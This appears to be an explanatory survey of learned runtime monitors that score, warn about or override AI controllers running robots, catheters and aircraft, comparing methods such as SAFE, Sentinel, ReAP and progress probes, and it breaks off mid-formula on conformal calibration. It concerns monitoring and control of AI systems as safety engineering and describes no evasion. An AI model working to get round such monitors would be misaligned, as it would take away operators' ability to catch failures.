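# Learned validity judges that warn about, or override, an AI system controlling a physical machine

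## What does a validity judge do in a machine's control loop?

A validity judge is a trained component that scores an AI system's outputs while the system runs a physical machine, and classifies them as valid or invalid. The machine may be a robot arm, a car, an aircraft on its landing approach or an industrial cooling plant. When the judge classifies an output as invalid, it can warn a person or replace the AI's command with something safer. Most research papers call this kind of component something else, such as a runtime monitor, failure detector or safety monitor.

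Engineers add validity judges to catch, during operation, the errors that testing before release misses. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give four reasons such a judge is needed. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has specified the limits of its competence. Its workings are hard to trace. There are too many possible camera images to test them all. And a network can be wrong while its confidence score is high, so that score cannot serve as the check.

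### The control loop and where a judge reads it

NIST's *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists the parts of an ordinary industrial loop. Sensors measure the process. A controller uses the measurements and the set points, which are the values the operators want, to compute commands. Actuators such as valves, switches and motors carry out the commands. Disturbances change the process, the sensors detect the change, and the cycle starts again.

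An AI-controlled machine uses this loop but replaces the conventional controller with a learned system, the AI controller. The equipment being controlled, such as an arm, a vehicle or a chiller, is called the plant. In many recent robots, the AI controller is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. These models often issue commands in short batches.

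Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that each action changes the surroundings and so changes the observations that feed the next decision. An error in a control loop can therefore affect later decisions. If a gripper closes a little early and nudges a bowl, the next image shows the bowl out of place, and the next command starts from that position.

A judge runs alongside the control loop. It receives a copy of one or more signals, turns them into a score, and compares the score with a threshold to reach a verdict. The mistakes it can catch depend a good deal on where in the loop it reads those signals.

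A validity judge can check the input before the AI controller processes it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a check for camera images of runways. It computes four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. Engineers can develop this kind of check independently of the controller. But according to Ferreira and colleagues, it is hard to tell which inputs a particular controller will get wrong without examining that controller.

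A validity judge can also read the activity inside the controller's network, which can distinguish failures that look the same from outside. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that tries to pick up a bowl but closes its gripper short of it. Someone watching the arm cannot tell whether the controller misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too soon. The paper's system, MIND, splits the network's activity into features and names those that reliably accompany one fact about the task. If the "gripper about to close" feature is active while the "gripper near the bowl" feature is not, MIND reports an early decision to close.

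According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA names three targets for monitoring: the model's input, its output, and the "situation representation" inside it. Established methods exist only for the input and output. The concern is that an image could look normal and yield a confident output even though the internal features that a good output depends on never became active. Monitoring the inside of a model is difficult, though. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer of a network to read, and different layers did best on different datasets.

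A judge can also read the proposed command before the machine carries it out, since a scene can look normal even when the controller is about to ruin it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with two parts. One scores the current camera view. The other also takes the proposed commands, predicts a compressed numerical description of the view after the robot has executed them, and scores that prediction. Either part can raise the alarm. In simulated manipulation tasks with a controller called OpenVLA, the first alarm in failing runs came on average 33% of the way through with both parts, against 45% with the current view alone (a failure without any alarm counts as 100%). With another controller, π0, the figures were 40% and 47%. Prediction does not account for all of the improvement. Two detectors tend to raise a first alarm sooner than one, and with π0 the predicting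 part on its own was hardly any earlier than the part that scored the current view.

Finally, a judge can assess what the machine has already done. Sentinel, a monitor from the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), combines two checks. A statistical test flags erratic behaviour, meaning abrupt changes over time in the controller's distribution of commands. A model that interprets images and text assesses whether the robot is making progress on its task. Gao and colleagues report that the two checks together found 18% more failures than either did alone. But Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them, so its warnings come too late for some machines.

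### Three meanings of "invalid"

So far, "invalid" has meant anything that might be wrong. Researchers mean at least three different things by it, and a judge that does well on one can do badly on another.

An output can be invalid because it breaks a known limit: a speed cap, a forbidden zone, a minimum distance, or the operating conditions for which the designers built the system. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, who runs a company called STATE16, works through a case. A warehouse robot moves at speed v, needs a time τ to react, and can brake at a rate a. With a safety margin m, its stopping distance is

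d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m.

A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds travels 0.30 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 1.6 metres per second squared takes another 0.45 metres, and a margin of 0.20 metres brings the clearance it needs to 0.95 metres. If something blocks its view and leaves only 0.8 metres of clearance that it can rely on, the command is invalid, however confident the controller is. An engineer can write this rule down without training a model and, as Dario and colleagues note of rule-based checks in general, can verify and certify it.

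A rule is hard to enforce when it depends on a quantity that a simple sensor cannot measure. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of emergency braking in a car. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser measures the distance to both but cannot tell them apart, and no useful rule about collisions refers to raw pixel values. So the car needs a neural network to find the pedestrians, and no written limit can determine whether the network is right.

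One common substitute is to check whether the system produced the output in a situation unlike its training data. Nobody can list all such situations in advance, so the judge has to learn from the training data what is ordinary. Even the runway check on brightness and edges, which uses only a few fixed ranges once it is running, gets those ranges from statistics of the training images rather than from anyone's knowledge of what is dangerous.

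Even then the boundary is blurred. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened an image classifier's test photographs step by step. At one setting, the classifier's accuracy had dropped from about 94% to 80%. No fact settles whether those pictures count as unlike the training data, so someone has to choose a cut-off.

A safety engineer wants to know whether the network's output is likely to lead to failure. Guérin and colleagues similarly define the perfect monitor for a classifier as one that rejects an input exactly when the network's answer differs from the true answer. A fixed rule for this would need the true answer while the machine is running, and a machine that had it would not need the network. The judge can therefore only estimate whether the answer is wrong, using signs that accompanied past errors. Predicting failure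 is harder still in a physical machine, because the failure lies in the future and many errors never lead to one. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, describe work on an obstacle detector whose mistakes threatened the car only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles.

A classifier can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. This one got four-fifths of the brightened pictures right, so a judge that rejected them all would have discarded mostly correct answers. It also got about 6% of the ordinary pictures wrong, and a judge that detects only unfamiliarity has no basis for rejecting those. Guérin and colleagues consider these missed errors the dangerous kind, because very good scores at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

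Dario and colleagues ran one check of each kind on the same 2,212 synthetic runway images. The network that located the runway made an error on about 20% of them. The check on operating limits compared the aircraft's position and angle with a permitted approach cone. The check for unfamiliar images used brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. The check for likely errors compared activity near the network's output with activity during correct detections.

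| Check | Rejected, and the network was wrong (share of all images) | Rejected, but the network was right (share of all images) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Unlike the training data | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Network likely wrong | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The error reductions from the separate checks nearly add up, so each check catches errors that the others miss. The needless discards also add up. Together, the checks removed about half of the errors but needlessly discarded almost a third of all images.

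The ranking of the checks changed on images that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The check for unfamiliar images rejected all of these failures, while the check for likely errors, which had offered the best trade-off on clean images, caught only about one in seventeen. In moderate fog, however, the check for unfamiliar images wrongly rejected 59% of all images, even though the network had interpreted them correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this sort still reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

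### A judge on a catheter robot

Rejecting a runway image does not by itself change an aircraft's movement. It is easier to see how a score affects physical movement in a medical robot built by Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), described in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*. Some brain-computer interfaces reach the brain through a vein, which avoids opening the patient's skull. An operator feeds a guidewire and a catheter from the jugular vein in the neck into the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein next to the brain's motor cortex, where a stent can hold recording electrodes. The operator uses repeated X-ray images to steer along a winding route that differs between patients. The researchers trained an AI controller to do the steering.

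They split the route into two tasks. Task A runs from the neck to the lower end of the sinus, a little over 20 centimetres with several junctions. Task B continues along the sinus for about 15 centimetres. The controller learned by trial and error, entirely in simulation, on a model of real human veins with random distortions. They kept a second model for testing. At each step, the controller receives the positions of three points near the tip of the wire, their previous positions, the target and its own last command. It receives no image or map of the vessel. It returns four speeds, one for pushing or pulling and one for rotating each of the two devices, the wire and the catheter.

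The judge is a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next. It is separate from the controller, and each task has its own. It receives the same information as the controller, plus the change since the previous step and a number for how far the run has progressed. This covers the input, the last command and the resulting motion, but nothing inside the controller. The researchers trained the judge on stored runs of the finished controller. They labelled each of the last 20 steps before a failure 1 and every other step 0, including all steps of successful runs. The score therefore estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next 20 steps.

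The score can trigger two responses. At 0.50 or above, the system displays a visual alert. This is a *warning* because it informs a person and leaves the AI controller in charge. In the physical experiments, the software could also act automatically. When the score stayed above 0.80 for six steps in a row, it replaced the controller's push-or-pull command for the guidewire with full withdrawal for ten steps. This is an *override* because it changes the command without waiting for anyone. The override is simple, since no separate fallback controller takes over and the AI resumes after the brief withdrawal. Or's wider list of responses to a proposed action consists of authorising it, modifying it, blocking it, switching to a fallback, or escalating to a person.

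Robertshaw and colleagues tested the warning in 1,000 simulated runs. A *missed failure* is a run that fails without a timely alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm in a run that would have gone well. *Lead time* is the time from the first alarm to the failure.

| Veins and task | Failed runs (of 250) | Failures with a warning | Successful runs with a false alarm | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
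| Training veins, A | 36 | 36 (100%) | 5 of 214 (2.3%) | 23 steps |
| Training veins, B | 4 | 4 (100%) | 2 of 246 (0.8%) | 22 steps |
| New veins, A | 145 | 144 (99.3%) | 7 of 105 (6.7%) | 27 steps |
| New veins, B | 21 | 21 (100%) | 2 of 229 (0.9%) | 22 steps |

The lead times correspond to roughly 3 seconds. Over all four conditions, the judge missed one of 206 failures and raised 16 false alarms in 794 successful runs. When the controller's success rate on Task A fell from 86% to 42% on new veins, the judge still caught all but one of the failures.

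These are very good numbers, but the prediction task may have been easier than it looks. A simulated run had 450 steps, about 60 seconds, to reach the target, and successful runs took 10 to 13 seconds on average. If most failed runs ran out of time, as these rules suggest, then a run still going after 50 seconds was almost certain to fail. A judge could predict that from elapsed time alone, and the progress number among its inputs may tell it how much time has passed.

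The lead time also needs a second look. Gao and colleagues observe that lead time is meaningful only when one has identified both the alarm and the failure event. A warning three seconds before the time limit may come after the wire is already stuck. On Task A in the new veins, the failed runs ended on average only 8% of the way to the target, so the trouble had probably begun long before the warning.

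The judge did less well in the physical runs, which used a real robot, real X-ray imaging and rigid 3D-printed veins, with five runs for each combination of task and anatomy. Fourteen of the 20 runs reached the target. In one failure the wire entered the wrong jugular vein, and in the other five it lodged somewhere along the route. The score rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs. In successful runs of Task A, the average score was above the warning threshold of 0.50 for much of the later part of the run, and in successful runs of Task B it climbed to between 0.40 and 0.60.

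Robertshaw and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions in use, in the wire's motion, the timing or the tracked coordinates. The timing had changed a great deal because the physical robot was slower than the simulated one. Successful physical runs took about 85 to 190 seconds on average.

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot determine whether the automatic withdrawal helped, because they ran no matched experiments with it switched off. If the wire backs up and the run then succeeds, the override may have rescued the run, or the run may have been one that would have succeeded anyway and the override only delayed it. Success after an override also doesn't show that the alarm was false, as Gao and colleagues note, because the override was meant to prevent the failure. Once a judge acts on the machine, nobody can determine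 its error rate from outcomes alone.

Robertshaw and colleagues mention that withdrawal could also do harm by prolonging the procedure, bringing the wire into repeated contact with the vessel wall, or interrupting a run that was about to recover by itself. The success rate would not reveal vessel damage, because a run counted as successful when the tip reached the target, and the researchers did not measure contact force or perforation. They describe the withdrawal as a proof of concept and want near-term use to remain under human supervision, with the operator deciding when to arm it. They also propose the missing experiment, which would compare an operator alone, an operator with warnings, and an automatic response.

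That comparison also matters for machines other than catheters. The same judge produced the score for both responses, and the designers had to decide whether to show its verdict to a person or use it to control the machine directly. A surgeon who gets a warning has perhaps three seconds to understand it and act, but with direct control, a false alarm moves a wire inside a patient's vein.

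## How does a judge learn to recognise invalid outputs?

The training material largely determines which failures a judge can catch. The catheter robot's judge learned from marked examples of its controller's own failures, which were easy to produce in simulation. On a physical machine, failures are harder to stage, and someone has to watch each recording to find where the trouble began. Other judges therefore learn from successful runs alone, from unmarked failed runs, or, in the case of a general-purpose vision-language model, from no runs of the robot at all.

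Researchers usually test a judge on recorded runs whose outcomes they already know, and two measures are common. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.0. Balanced accuracy requires a score threshold above which the judge raises an alarm. It is the average of the share of failed runs that get an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not, and guessing again gives 0.5.

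### Distance from familiar data

A novelty detector scores how different the current situation is from those in its training data. It can learn from normal operation alone. Typically, a neural network converts each camera image from successful runs into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. The judge stores these embeddings and, during operation, measures how far each new image's embedding is from the nearest stored ones. Other versions replace the store with a small network. Random network distillation, for example, trains one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on familiar data. The judge uses the copying error as the score because the error is larger on data unlike the training data.

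As with the brightened photographs, an unusual input need not lead to an error. Christopher Agia's thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes experiments from 2024 in which two mobile robots with arms had to close a box. The controller succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in its training data and in 41% of runs with boxes of other sizes. Agia tried three detectors based on embedding distance. With familiar boxes, they raised no alarm in at least 95% of the successful runs. With unfamiliar boxes, they flagged every run, including the successes, so their alarms gave no more information than the size of the box.

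The same type of detector did well in another of Agia's tasks, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. In that task, the unusual situations were the ones where the controller failed. Whether unusual situations predict failure depends on the task and the controller, and an engineer who has seen no failures cannot check whether they do.

Vision-language-action models make this harder, because their makers want them to attempt tasks that were absent from the training data. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tested three novelty detectors on such a model, π0.5, in simulated tabletop tasks. When the detectors had trained on successful runs of all six tasks, their AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.90. It fell to between 0.63 and 0.67 on tasks left out of their training. On a physical arm, the same detectors did not get worse on new tasks, but their AUROC was already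 low on tasks they had trained on, averaging between 0.54 and 0.69 when scored moment by moment.

Researchers can also pick the wrong judge if they rank candidates by how well they spot images unlike the network's training data. Guérin and colleagues found that this ranking does not identify the judge that best detects the network's errors.

### Signs of failure inside the controller

If failed runs are available, a judge can learn what failure looks like instead of treating everything new as suspect. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge on the internal features of vision-language-action models. They had plotted the features of one such model, π0-FAST, in two dimensions and found that failing runs from different tasks landed in the same region, which they called a "failure zone". In one run, the features entered the zone only after the robot dropped a pot.

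The judge, also called SAFE, reads the numbers in the controller's final layer just before the controller turns them into movements. Gu and colleagues recorded successful and failed runs and gave each run a single label, so nobody had to find the moment of failure. They then trained two small networks. One, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), looks at each step separately and adds up the results:

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

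Here e is the set of features at one step, g is the network, and σ squeezes the network's output into the range from 0 to 1. After t steps, the score lies between 0 and t. Training pushes it towards t in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones by minimising

L = Σ (t − s(t)) over all steps of failed runs + Σ s(t) over all steps of successful runs.

Every term added to the score is positive, so the score can never fall, even if the robot recovers from a mistake. The other network, an LSTM, carries memory from step to step and outputs a new score between 0 and 1 each time, so its score can fall. Its training applies cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, at every step. Both networks have only one or two layers. Training takes less than a minute, and running them adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

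Gu and colleagues tested SAFE in simulation with OpenVLA and versions of π0. They used LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten long household tasks, and SimplerEnv, with four tasks for each of two robots. They kept three LIBERO-10 tasks and one SimplerEnv task per robot out of training. The table shows AUROC averaged over the simulations.

| Judge | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 |
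| SAFE, LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance to nearest stored features | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Learned novelty detector (LogpZO) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Consistency of successive plans | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Controller's own output probabilities (best version) | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The last two rows leave out some controllers because those methods do not apply to all of them. Gu and colleagues gave the baseline in the distance row the failed runs as well as the successful ones. Its score was the distance to stored features from successes minus the distance to stored features from failures. It matched SAFE on familiar tasks and came within about four points of it on new tasks, so much of the benefit seems to come from having failures to compare with, and only a modest part from the trained network.

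On a physical Franka arm, the results were much weaker. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and kept three tasks out of training at a time. SAFE's MLP was the best judge, but no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on new tasks. The researchers suspect that the failures had less in common because the physical tasks were more varied. A plot of the features showed no clear failure zone.

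In LIBERO simulations, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A judge that only counted seconds would therefore get a perfect score. Gu and colleagues removed this advantage by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one before they compared scores. The catheter robot's judge may have had the same advantage.

Using one label for the whole run has a cost. Suppose a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl. SAFE's training treats the correct grasp as part of a failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, keep the single label but use it differently. Their training compares a failed run with a successful one and looks only at the highest score in each. It applies a penalty of

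max(0, m − highest score in failed run + highest score in successful run),

so the penalty disappears once the failed run's peak exceeds the successful run's peak by the margin m. The network is free to place the peak wherever failures differ most from successes. A further term finds the sharpest jump in the score during a failed run, treats it as the start of the failure, and requires the average score after the jump to be higher than the average before it.

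This improved balanced accuracy on new tasks in every test. In LIBERO-10, it rose from 0.78 with SAFE's MLP to 0.83 for OpenVLA, and from 0.80 to 0.89 for π0. On a physical arm running π0.5, it rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for tasks with cubes and from 0.88 to 0.97 for kitchen tasks. SAFE was slightly ahead only on the cube tasks that both judges had trained on. To check that the labels made the difference, Park and colleagues retrained their judge with the run's label copied to every step, and its accuracy fell by about 19 points.

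MIND, the monitor that uses named features, also learns from failures, but a laboratory may have few of them. Ahmed and colleagues' physical test, on a task with a stove, included only 11 failures and 8 successes. MIND caught 8 of the failures and raised one false alarm. The typical alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. The AUROC was 0.84, but with so few runs the uncertainty ranged from 0.64 to 1.00. In simulation, they also tried a version that uses the controller's raw activity instead of named features. On two groups of tasks it raised alarms sooner, but 29% to 38% of its alarms came before the failure had begun, compared with 7% to 21% for the named features. Such an early alarm may correctly predict the failure, or it may only reflect a difficult starting position.

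Judges that read internal features depend on the controller they learned from. Gu and colleagues had to train separate judges for two versions of the same model because the versions had different internal features. If a controller were retrained, its judge would presumably need retraining on a new set of failures.

### Plans that change and tasks that stall

Some judges do not need examples of failure because they check for a property that successful runs share. Sentinel, the monitor from Agia's thesis, checks whether the controller is sticking to its plan, as a controller tends to do when it is working normally.

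Many controllers propose a batch of movements, carry out the first few, and then propose a new batch. If a batch covers 16 steps and the robot executes 8, the old and new plans both cover the other 8. Sentinel compares the plans over this overlap. It samples many plans at each point and measures the statistical distance between the two collections, because a good controller may be equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and two single plans could differ for that reason alone. It adds up these distances during the run, and a large total indicates that the controller's plans keep changing. Sentinel needs successful runs only to measure how large the total normally gets.

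In the box-closing task, this check caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm on 94% of successes, including successes with the unfamiliar boxes on which the novelty detectors had failed. But the check depends on failures being erratic, and a controller can follow a consistent plan that puts an object in the wrong place. When Agia created conditions in which the controller mostly failed steadily, for example by stalling or drifting away from its target, the check caught only 44% of failures.

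These figures are from 2024 and from controllers much smaller than today's. The check has had mixed results on vision-language-action models. In Gu and colleagues' tests, it scored at least 0.83 with π0-FAST but below 0.5, worse than guessing, with π0. They could sample only 10 plans at each step, whereas the original used 256. Bhardwaj and colleagues got 0.48 with π0.5. OpenVLA issues one movement at a time, so it has no overlapping plans for the check to compare.

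Steady failures call for a measure of progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues extract one from the controller's internal activity with a linear probe, which multiplies each internal number by a learned weight and adds up the results. They take successful demonstrations and label each moment with the fraction of the time remaining, so the label falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Nobody has to label anything by hand. The probe learns to predict this fraction from the controller's activity. During operation, the judge compares the prediction with what the clock suggests:

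score = predicted fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Here t is the elapsed time and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs average 20 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe then outputs 0.60, the score is 0.35, and the robot is well behind.

In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful runs and tested it on 600 runs of π0.5, half of them failures. Its AUROC was 0.91, just below the 0.93 of SAFE's MLP, whose training also included 300 failed runs. On new tasks both scored 0.90. The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the time SAFE's MLP needs, but it detects failures late. At a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it had caught no failures a quarter of the way through a run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. SAFE's LSTM had caught 37% by halfway and 72% by the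 end.

Part of the probe's score, the term t/μ, grows with time whatever the controller is doing, so the score rises unless the predicted fraction falls at least as fast. Once a run has lasted 1.5 times the average, even a probe output of zero gives a score of 0.5. If failed runs last longer than successful ones, elapsed time alone helps the judge tell them apart, and Bhardwaj and colleagues do not include it among their baselines. The controller's activity evidently contributes a good deal too, because the AUROC was only 0.61 when they used the same formula with activity from a different model, which estimates progress from robot videos.

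Results on a physical arm were mixed. The researchers recorded 20 runs of each of six tasks and scored the judges at every moment of each run. They report an average AUROC of 0.78 for the probe, the highest of any judge. But the plain mean of the probe's six task scores is 0.72, lower than the 0.76 mean for the novelty detector LogpZO. The probe scored 0.87 on stacking blocks but only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans without a spill. A few spilled beans take up a tiny part of the image, and the pouring movement can continue as normal, so Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the controller's activity barely changes. Oddly, the pouring score rose to 0.84 when the probe had not trained on that task. With only 20 runs per task, individual task scores are not very reliable.

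### Forecasting what a command will do

All of these judges use evidence already present in the scene or the controller. ReAP, the monitor with one part for the current view and another for the proposed commands, also estimates the outcome of the next movements.

In the first of two training stages, Liu and colleagues teach a detector to score camera views for risk. An existing image network converts each view into features, and a smaller trained network turns these into a compact description and a risk score between 0 and 1. Each training run has a single label, success or failure. Every view from a successful run gets a target score of 0. In a failed run, the target rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This is a rough guess about when things go wrong, but it avoids labelling the opening seconds of a failed run as a failure.

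In the second stage, the researchers freeze the detector and train the predictor, which predicts the next description from the current one and the proposed commands. It doesn't generate an image, because that would take much longer. The frozen detector then scores the predicted description as if it had come from a real camera view. Recorded runs include what happened next, so the researchers can compare each prediction with the actual outcome during training.

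Liu and colleagues mainly evaluate ReAP by a measure that gives earlier alarms a higher score. It averages the fraction of a failed run left when the alarm sounds (0 for a missed failure) and the share of successful runs without an alarm. The table compares ReAP with the best of the other judges by this measure and by ordinary balanced accuracy. RoboTwin is another simulated benchmark, Fast-WAM is a controller, and FIPER is a judge that combines novelty with uncertainty about the controller's movements.

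| Controller and tasks | ReAP, early-alarm measure | Best other judge | ReAP, balanced accuracy | Best other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.701 | 0.622 (SAFE) | 0.770 | 0.808 (FIPER) |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.780 | 0.758 (SAFE) | 0.865 | 0.874 (random network distillation) |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.701 | 0.667 (random network distillation) | 0.785 | 0.815 (FIPER) |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.651 | 0.578 (SAFE) | 0.779 | 0.636 (SAFE) |

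ReAP did best on early alarms in all four settings, but on balanced accuracy in only one. With OpenVLA, FIPER was more accurate, but its first alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed run. ReAP's earlier alarms may justify its lower accuracy for a machine that needs time to react.

The researchers also tested whether the predictor uses the commands. When they gave a trained predictor commands from a different run of the same task, its early-alarm score fell from 0.683 to 0.618, so the commands do matter. However, the error in the predicted description grew by only about 7%, which suggests that most of the prediction comes from the current view. When they retrained the predictor with all commands set to zero, the score fell to 0.520, but this drop probably overstates the value of the commands. A predictor without commands could still have matched the detector's own score of 0.671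 by predicting no change. The retrained version did much worse, so something besides the missing information must have gone wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on a physical robot running π0.5 as it folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. ReAP had the best or joint best balanced accuracy on all three tasks, between 0.71 and 0.90, though SAFE scored slightly better on the early-alarm measure for cloth folding. The software recorded alarms without changing what the robot did. The detector took about 10 milliseconds per view, and the predictor added about 14 milliseconds to the controller's 67.

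This kind of forecast covers only the proposed batch of commands and can include only what the cameras show. If a gripper squeezes an object too hard, ReAP has no evidence of the problem until the damage becomes visible.

### Asking a vision-language model

Someone watching a robot can often tell that a task is going badly without having seen that robot fail before. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in ordinary language, may be able to do the same. If so, engineers need only a description of the task and no training runs.

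Sentinel uses a vision-language model to catch the steady failures that its consistency check misses. The prompt contains the task, the camera images so far, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model reasons in writing and then answers "ok" or "failure". The sequence of images was essential. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified every successful box-closing run as a failure when it was given only one image. When it was given the video, it accepted 91% of the successes and caught 77% of the failures. In the tests where the controller mostly failed steadily, adding the vision-language model to the consistency check raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93% and the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

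Agia also tested the combination on 10 successful and 10 failed runs of a physical robot pushing a chair under a table. The consistency check alone caught eight failures, the vision-language model alone caught nine, and the two together caught all ten, with one false alarm. In 2024, when this work was done, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond. Agia argued that this was acceptable because a robot that is merely stuck does not need an immediate response.

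Smaller models that run locally are faster, but still slow for a control loop. Park and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the same sort of question while OpenVLA attempted the LIBERO-10 tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B took 2.3 seconds per step and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71, while their own judge took a millisecond and reached 0.84. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the vision-language model, because a single answer of "failure" at any step marked the whole run as a failure, and a long run gives many chances for a mistaken answer. A larger model might well be more accurate, but the delay would remain a problem.

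Further training can make a general model more accurate. Robometer, a model with 4 billion parameters, estimates progress from robot videos. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulations, its AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.92 after further training on successes and failures from the same tasks. That is about as good as the linear probe, but Robometer took 550 milliseconds per check, roughly 20,000 times as long. The further training also removes the main advantage of a general model, which is that it needs no examples of failure.

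A vision-language model also serves as a judge in *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), where it decides when a person should take over a delivery robot on a pavement. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives two pictures, one with the robot's predicted path drawn on it and one with the path a human operator took, and answers yes or no to whether a takeover is required. Under a separate rule, a takeover is required if more than 10% of the robot's predicted path overlaps with obstacles or other impassable areas.

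This judge could not run unchanged on a moving robot, because it relies on the human's path, which exists only in the recording. Ma and colleagues used it in replays of 29 recorded scenes to estimate how often a person would have to step in. They report that their system reduced this involvement by 44% when people gave high-level instructions instead of steering. They do not report how long the judge took to answer or how often it agreed with human operators, so its mistakes may have affected the 44% figure by an unknown amount.

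### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Needs failed runs? | Added time per check | Failures it catches best | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | No | 0.2 to 16 ms | Those in unusual scenes | Errors in ordinary scenes |
| Internal features (SAFE, Hide-and-Seek) | Yes | About 1 ms or less | Those that resemble the controller's earlier failures | New types of failure |
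| Consistency of plans (Sentinel) | No | About 160 ms | Erratic movement | Confident mistakes |
| Progress probe | No | 0.03 ms | Stalling and falling behind | Small, sudden accidents |
| Forecast of consequences (ReAP) | Yes | About 24 ms | Harm visible soon after the next commands | Harm that cameras do not show |
| Vision-language model | No, unless trained further | 0.5 to 14 s | Visible lack of progress | Brief or subtle errors |

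The times give only a rough idea of scale because they come from different computers and the researchers count different steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues list the consistency check at 0.4 milliseconds, which apparently leaves out the time to generate the extra plans. Liu and colleagues include that time and get 224 milliseconds, compared with 67 for the controller alone.

The accuracy figures are even harder to compare between papers. Liu and colleagues and Park and colleagues both tested SAFE's MLP on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10. Liu's group reports a balanced accuracy of 0.69, while Park's group reports 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The two groups divided the runs differently and averaged over different thresholds. Their results for this one judge differ by more than most pairs of rival judges do within either paper.

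## How does a score become a verdict?

The choice of threshold trades false alarms against missed failures. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on it. A monitor estimates the probability that the aircraft will come too close to a vehicle, and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A low threshold makes the aircraft abandon many landings that would have gone well, while a high one lets it continue some approaches that end badly.

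*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between catching failures in time and raising false alarms for VLA-TuG, a judge that reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. On simulated tasks from its training set, one threshold caught 53% of failures by the time they began and raised false alarms in 9% of successful runs. A lower threshold caught 83% by then but raised false alarms in 29% of successful runs. Early alarms alone do not make a judge good. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a judge that flags every run immediately has a very short detection time but is useless.

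Choosing a threshold is harder when the score is not a reliable probability of failure, so engineers often derive the threshold from recorded runs. The score from *SAFE*'s simpler network, for example, is a running total. The catheter robot's score was meant to be a probability, but it was often above the warning threshold in successful physical runs.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold to keep false alarms within a set limit, using successful runs that the judge has not trained on. Suppose an engineer has 99 of these runs and wants false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs.

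The engineer plays each run through the judge and writes down the highest score at any step. This gives 99 numbers, one per run, which the engineer sorts from smallest to largest. The threshold's position in the sorted list is

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

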